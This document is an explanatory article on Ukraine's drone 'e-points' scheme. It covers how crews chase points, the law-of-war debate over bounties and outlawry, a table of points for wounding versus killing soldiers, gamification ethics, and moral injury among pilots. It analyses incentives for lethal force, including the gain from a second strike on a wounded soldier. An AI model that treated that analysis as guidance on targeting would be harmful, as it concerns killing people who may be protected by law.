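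These assessments make the monthly target harder to interpret. Zelenskyy said in January 2026 that Russian losses of about 50,000 a month would exceed the reinforcements Russia could send. Brovdi had put Russian replacements at about 35,000 a month in 2025. By that estimate, the April total was already enough to match replacements, but only if none of the wounded returned to duty.

### Chasing points

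Kofman's doubt about killing infantry is close to a more general criticism of the scheme. The essay *The Ukraine War and the Kill Market* applies Goodhart's law to the points, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people gain by raising it. Ukraine is fighting to hold territory and protect its people, but it cannot easily measure one drone crew's contribution to either. It has to reward something that reviewers can count, and crews may get better at raising that count without bringing the country closer to its aims.

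The essay also describes a reward that worked well. In the eighteenth century Britain paid sea captains for every convict who boarded a ship to Australia, and about a third died on one voyage. When it began paying only for those who arrived alive, survival rose to 99 percent. The government could count the result it wanted. Killing an infantryman only contributes to the result Ukraine wants, and how much it contributes depends on where the soldier was and what the soldier was about to do.

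In *Gamified War in Ukraine*, Al-Majdalani (2026) warns that crews could pick targets with high point values but little tactical importance, or send several drones at something another team is already attacking. They could also take greater risks to climb the rankings and neglect work that earns fewer points, such as reconnaissance, repair and resupply. Al-Majdalani does not name a unit that has done any of these things.

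The most direct testimony comes from a soldier called Dymytro, who wrote to the BBC to complain that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Finishing off a damaged tank earns up to 20 extra points, enough for 15 standard FPV drones. Some of these strikes may still make military sense, because Russian crews can recover and repair a damaged tank. This is one soldier's account, and there are no published figures on how often it happens.

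A pilot with the call sign Red gave The New York Times a similar account. Russian vehicles had become so rare that when one appeared there was "basically a line of drones waiting to strike it", Firstpost reported. The points may add to the number of drones waiting, but crews with few vehicles to attack would probably line up without them.

The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and got mixed answers. Jack, from the 22nd Mechanised Brigade, said worn-out soldiers found the rewards "a decent motivation". A soldier called Snake said points would not stop people from deserting.

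Officers also say that orders limit how far crews can chase points. "Our mission always comes first," an officer in the Achilles regiment told Taipei Times. Units that earn few points still receive central supplies. Points buy only equipment, so pilots have less reason to cheat than they would for a personal bonus. But the cash payments that Bohachuk described weaken that safeguard.

In response to criticism that the scheme neglected some kinds of work, the government now awards points for reconnaissance, resupply and evacuation. Al-Majdalani notes that evacuating a wounded soldier by robot earns more than hitting an infantry position. Soldiers who hold a trench are harder to reward because there is little to film on a day without a Russian breakthrough. dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense will expand the "E-points" program* reports that the ministry planned to include front-line infantry later.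 Laichter's account of the changes up to December 2026 does not mention this.

A unit that scores well gets more drones, which can help it score again, while an equally skilled unit in a quiet sector finds fewer targets. Some of this inequality is intentional. Without figures for each unit's points and opportunities, outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme rewards skill or being on a busy stretch of front. The monthly rankings do change somewhat, with Condor's battalion falling from first in January 2025 to sixth in May.

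Those rankings bring publicity, which helps units raise private donations. Pavlo Yelizarov, commander of the drone unit Lasar's Group, told Shuster that the rankings also help Russia decide which units to attack. Yelizarov thought a professional army should have its own ways of judging strikes and distributing drones, and the group initially refused to join the scheme. It joined at the end of 2024 and then regularly ranked near the top. Yelizarov still considers the publicity dangerous but accepts that the scheme has made Ukraine's drone warfare more efficient.

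Officials can change a point value if it leads crews to pursue the wrong targets, as Brovdi tried to do in June 2025 when infantry were getting too little attention. But Al-Majdalani warns that a unit that has specialised in one kind of target may be badly prepared when the rewards change.

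## The legal and ethical dispute

The law of armed conflict allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants, so a Ukrainian drone crew may strike a Russian infantryman even when he is asleep in a dugout. Lawyers debating Army of Drones Bonus have therefore asked whether a state may reward such killings, and whether the reward could lead crews to kill people whom the law protects.

### Outlawry and bounties

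Outlawry means declaring enemies outside the law's protection and inviting others to kill them. A bounty is a reward for an enemy's death, such as a price on an officer's head or an offer for someone "dead or alive". Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches law at West Point, concluded in a January 2026 Lieber Institute analysis that the scheme does not appear to amount to outlawry or otherwise break the law of armed conflict.

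The ban on outlawry goes back to the Lieber Code, the rules the Union army issued in 1863 during the American Civil War. American military manuals repeated versions of it for much of the twentieth century. But the main treaties, from the Hague Regulations of 1907 to the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, do not mention outlawry, and neither does the Red Cross's study of customary law. The United States dropped the word from its manual in 2015 but kept a passage on bounties.

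Alcala thinks two more specific rules now serve the purpose of the old ban. One forbids attacks on people who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture or disabling wounds. The other forbids denying quarter, meaning refusing to take prisoners or fighting on the basis that nobody will survive. Ukraine has not declared Russian soldiers outlaws or offered a reward for anyone "dead or alive", and it awards points for attacks that the law already permits.

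Russia pays its own rewards in cash, reportedly $2,400 for destroying a helicopter and $12,000 for capturing a Leopard tank. Shuster adds that soldiers can earn thousands of dollars for taking a village. Alcala sees no outlawry problem in the equipment bonuses because they do not reward attacks on people. On this narrow point, the Russian payments are easier to defend than the Ukrainian points, though they may be worse in other ways. Beehner and Poltorakov (2026), in *How the Gamification of the Battlefield Is Reshaping War*, argue that the financial incentives in Russia's Rubicon drone system corrode military discipline. Poltorakov is a major in the Ukrainian army, so this is one side's judgement of the other.

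The British manual on the law of armed conflict, which Alcala quotes, is harder to reconcile with Ukraine's scheme. It bans bounties on individuals and rewards for "the killing or wounding of all enemies", or of a class of them, such as officers. Taken literally, this ban covers the 12 points for killing any Russian soldier and the 8 for wounding one. The higher values for drone operators look like a reward for attacking a class. The manual allows rewards for capturing enemies unharmed, so the 120 points for a prisoner would be lawful if the prisoner was not hurt.

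Alcala does not apply this wider ban to the scheme, but the rest of the analysis suggests how Ukraine could respond. A national manual records how one state reads the law and does not bind another. Canada's and Germany's manuals do not mention outlawry at all. Two of the usual reasons for banning bounties also fit the scheme badly, because only military units can earn e-points. The US manual warns that rewards draw private persons into the fighting, often without discipline, and the legal scholar A.P.V. Rogers suggested that rewards blur the line between soldiers and civilians.

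A third reason does apply, which is that a reward for killing can tempt soldiers to attack someone who is trying to surrender. An offer of the same sum "dead or alive" also gives them no incentive to capture him instead. The scheme differs because a prisoner earns ten times as many points as a kill. Alcala's conclusion is probably right about treaty law, but British forces would struggle to reconcile a similar scheme with the British manual.

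### Does it matter that units are paid in drones?

The passage in the British manual refers to "rewards" without specifying their form or recipient, so its wording could cover drones for a battalion as well as cash for a pilot.

There is still a good argument for treating the points scheme differently from a bounty. Armies have long tried to give scarce weapons to the units that use them well. If a general sent extra drones to a battalion because it had killed many Russians the month before, few lawyers would call that a bounty. The scheme allocates weapons on a similar basis, using a list of point values. Greed is also less of a motive, since pilots cannot take home anything that the points buy. Some commanders pay cash for destroyed equipment, but this resembles Russia's bonuses and does not put a price on people.

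However, paying in equipment doesn't remove the pressure to claim points. Units need drones to survive, and a crew that is running out may want them more than money. According to *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*, some infantry units created drone teams so they could take part and earn equipment.

Ukraine also had little choice about the form of the reward. Shuster reports that it was spending more than 30 percent of its GDP on defence and could barely cover military salaries, let alone Russian-style bonuses.

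### Video as a check on unlawful strikes

Majors Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, both US Army lawyers, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the scheme can encourage crews to obey the law. The footage that a crew must submit shows what it attacked and may show what it did to avoid harming civilians. When deciding whether to strike, the crew knows that investigators can examine this footage later. The footage can also clear soldiers of false accusations. Bird and Lukomski add that a state shop lets the government check weapons for security flaws and legality, which is harder when units buy their own.

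They concede that the argument has gaps. They found no reporting on whether units must submit all their footage, so a crew might withhold footage of a doubtful strike and lose only the points. The archive would then contain only the strikes that crews were willing to show. The video requirement would do more to discourage crews from claiming points for unlawful strikes than from carrying them out.

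Bird and Lukomski also accept that a unit chasing points might attack on incomplete intelligence, but they reply that Ukraine is too short of weapons for its crews to waste them. The scheme weakens that reply, because a crew could earn enough points to replace its standard FPV drones even if most of them missed. After the September increase in points for infantry, a crew unsure of what it had seen in a treeline could make even more mistakes and still replace its drones.

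The scheme does not appear to give anyone the job of questioning operational decisions, as Bird and Lukomski note. Brave1's reviewers check that a hit took place, not whether it was lawful. The two lawyers' examples of useful military footage include the video of a 2007 American helicopter attack in Baghdad, which the public saw only when WikiLeaks published it in 2010. Footage can support a prosecution, as Alcala also argues, but someone with the authority to investigate has to look at it. Neither article names a case in which a video submitted for points led to an investigation.

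### Wounded and surrendering soldiers

The first protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or is too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they fight on or try to escape. A wounded soldier who can still shoot remains a lawful target.

The point values published in autumn 2025 gave crews a reason to kill a soldier they had already wounded. This is an inference from the values, and neither West Point article describes a crew doing it. The table assumes that a crew attacks again with one standard FPV drone and that reviewers then replace the wounding points with kill points.

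| | Ordinary soldier | Drone operator |
|---|---|---|
| Points for wounding | 8 | 15 |
| Points for killing | 12 | 25 |
| Extra points for killing | 4 | 10 |
| Extra points minus the cost of the second drone | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Success rate at which the second drone pays for itself | 33% | 13% |

A crew gains only four more points by killing a wounded soldier with a second strike, though those points would buy three more drones. The gain would be 12 points if the scheme paid nothing for wounding, and zero if it paid the same for a disabling wound as for a kill.

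The reward for prisoners gives crews a strong incentive to capture rather than kill. A capture earns 120 points, so a crew would score more on average by attempting one than by taking a certain kill, as long as the attempt had more than a one in ten chance of success. According to Beehner and Poltorakov, Russian troops surrendered a position to the 3rd Assault Brigade in June 2025 when it had only drones and ground robots there. Zelenskyy described a similar operation in April 2026, though The Washington Post could not verify it.

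But a soldier with a shattered leg can't follow a drone to Ukrainian lines, as one who can walk could, so a unit earns the 120 points for capturing him only if soldiers or a robot can fetch him. The capture reward therefore does least for the people most likely to be hors de combat because of their wounds, while the extra points for killing still apply to them.

Crews may also have to decide very quickly whether someone is surrendering. The Russian soldier in the Spartan Brigade's videos threw up his hands and ran at the last moment. Raised hands can be a sign of surrender or a reflex, and running suggests an attempt to escape. The Post described panic but did not say that he was surrendering. Its description does not establish whether he had clearly shown an intention to surrender, or whether the pilot had time to recognise it. Alcala warns that rewards may affect how soldiers act in such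 doubtful cases.

It is unclear whether the scheme's own rules bar claims for strikes on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Bird and Lukomski write that it "presumably" awards points only for lawful strikes, and Alcala cites no specific rule. Attacking someone who is hors de combat is illegal regardless of the scheme's rules. An explicit rule would still help, because it would remove the reward for such strikes and require reviewers to look for signs of surrender or helplessness.

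Automation could make those signs harder to act on. Shuster reported in September 2025 that some units were experimenting with drones whose software could decide when to fire, and that strikes by these drones could earn points. "A kill is a kill," Fedorov said. The developer of the Vampire had fully autonomous targeting technology but had not released it to units because he first wanted a reliable way to prevent errors.

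### The charge that points trivialise killing

The way a government rewards a strike can be wrong even if the strike is lawful. Richard Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, raised this concern in the *Heywood Quarterly* in August 2026 after visiting Ukrainian command posts. *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine 'kill zone'* (Parker, 2026) describes a large screen showing the number of Russians killed that day, week and month. The total rose by eight during a two-hour visit.

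Knighton was uncomfortable with what he called the gamification of killing. (Parker's article prints "glamorification" in one place, probably by mistake, since its introduction and a Russian translation both have "gamification".) The Russian state news site Vesti.ru, which ran the story under a headline about London's horror, also quotes him as suspecting that many people would share his distaste. His objection was moral, and neither account reports him calling the scheme illegal. Parker also reports that he admired Ukraine's resolve.

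Alcala quotes a remark by Gyunduz Mamedov, a former Ukrainian prosecutor who advises the armed forces on the ethics of drone warfare. Mamedov told Shuster that Ukraine wants its people to return from the war "as human beings, not as killing machines". He said some of the new systems make that harder because the war can start to feel less real. He was talking about drone technology in general as well as the points scheme.

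Gamification means adding features of games, such as scores, rankings and rewards, to other activities. Beehner and Poltorakov place it among the methods armies have long used to overcome people's reluctance to kill, including drill, ideology, and drink or drugs, and do not consider it good or bad in itself. Al-Majdalani is more worried about what happens to moral and legal judgement when it is built into software. The designers decide what counts and how much it is worth, and the user sees a score but not the reasoning behind it.

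A drone developer allied with Fedorov told Shuster that pilots could one day fight without knowing whether their screens showed a simulation or a real battle, as the children do in the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*. He called it a thought experiment. Crews in the existing scheme know that they are killing people and have to prove their kills.

### How defenders reply

Officials say the scheme is a way to motivate units and supply them quickly, not a game, according to Al-Majdalani. They also point to the rewards for evacuating the wounded and for using robots on dangerous supply runs. Fedorov undercut the claim that it is not a game when he told Shuster that he wanted "to gamify" the war and make combat feel more like a video game to Ukrainian troops.

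Fedorov first proposed the points scheme in the summer of 2023, but senior Ukrainian officers rejected it. "The idea seemed insane to them," he told Shuster. About a year later, Zelenskyy ordered the generals to go ahead. Fedorov did not say whether their objections were ethical or practical.

Murphy, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, offers a fuller defence in *Gamifying Ukraine's Army of Drones* (2026), which argues that the scheme is mainly an innovation in procurement and logistics. Ukraine is fighting a war of attrition and urgently needs to get equipment to its units. Murphy thinks critics rely too much on ideas from the American drone campaigns of the "war on terror", and that the points are a response to digital warfare rather than its cause.

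Murphy is right that supply is central to the scheme, since points can only be used to obtain equipment. But a procurement system can still affect how its users think about killing, particularly if it counts deaths. Murphy accepts that the moral, psychological and legal questions are real.

Soldiers who support the scheme tend to cite morale. The founder of one drone unit told Shuster that tired people find it hard to continue on patriotism alone, and that the points give them "an extra push". A Swedish master sergeant, writing for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, considers the scheme no more "morbid" than the sniper competitions armies have held for decades. Sweden once gave conscripts medals and small sums of money for good marksmanship. The comparison shows that soldiers respond to scores and prizes, but shooting competitions don't involve killing, so it doesn't resolve the ethical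 complaint.

Wartime examples are closer to Ukraine's scheme. Reason's *Ukraine Turns Real-Life Kills into Video Game Thrills for Drone Pilots* points out that air forces used film to confirm kills in the Second World War and that pilots competed over their totals. In June 1942 Stalin ordered payments of 2,000 roubles for each enemy bomber shot down, 1,500 for a transport plane and 1,000 for a fighter. Confirmation was to come from photographs, ground troops and several crews. Distinguished Soviet units could also become "Guards" units, which received better equipment.

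Counting kills, checking them and rewarding successful units are old practices. Stalin's payments, however, were for shooting down aircraft, and they were no smaller if the pilot parachuted to safety. Reason acknowledges that the Ukrainian scheme extends this kind of monitoring from aircraft to individual soldiers. This extension most troubles the scheme's critics, and it is not covered by the Soviet precedent.

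### Moral injury

Critics worry that points will make operators feel too little about killing. Operators may also suffer moral injury, which is lasting psychological harm from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates their own moral beliefs. In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, Enemark applies the idea to drone operators and argues that it offers a way to judge drone violence besides the traditional principles of just war.

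There is little evidence from Ukraine about psychological harm to drone pilots. In autumn 2024 the psychologist of a leading drone unit told Shuster that pilots seldom showed signs of psychological damage because the violence was "more abstract to them". His patients mostly came to him after trips to the front. The scheme was then in its second month, too early for him to judge its effects.

*Never look at the face* (Terajima, 2026) includes varied accounts from former pilots. Serhii, who believes he killed about 130 people, said drone work was easier than infantry service because the screen kept out the smells and screams. He also compared the number of dead with the few hundred people left in his home village. Mariia called killing Russian soldiers "a joy" and said working in a crew felt like playing a video game. She saw the excitement as psychological protection. Dmytro Havinskyi remembered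 his strikes like scenes from a frightening film, but felt that something from them remained inside him.

Havinskyi stopped hunting Russian soldiers with drones in 2023, before the scheme existed, so his experience shows how remote killing can affect a pilot even without points. Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth, who has studied British Reaper drone crews, told Terajima that trauma can emerge years later, even in pilots who do not yet realise that the work has affected them.

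The scheme's demand for proof could add to that burden, although crews would often check the result of a strike anyway. Havinskyi's main rule was never to look at a soldier's face, but in the video the Spartan Brigade submitted for points, the surveillance drone zooms in on the dead man's face. Bird and Lukomski suggest that reviewing and justifying strikes may restore some of the accountability that distance takes away. Reviewing strikes could instead make the images harder to forget, or so routine that they stop meaning much.

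No published study appears to examine moral injury among crews in the scheme. Researchers would need to separate the effect of the points from that of killing through a camera, but almost every Ukrainian drone unit now both earns points and kills through a camera. If Lee's findings apply to these crews, some of the harm may appear only long after they stop flying.
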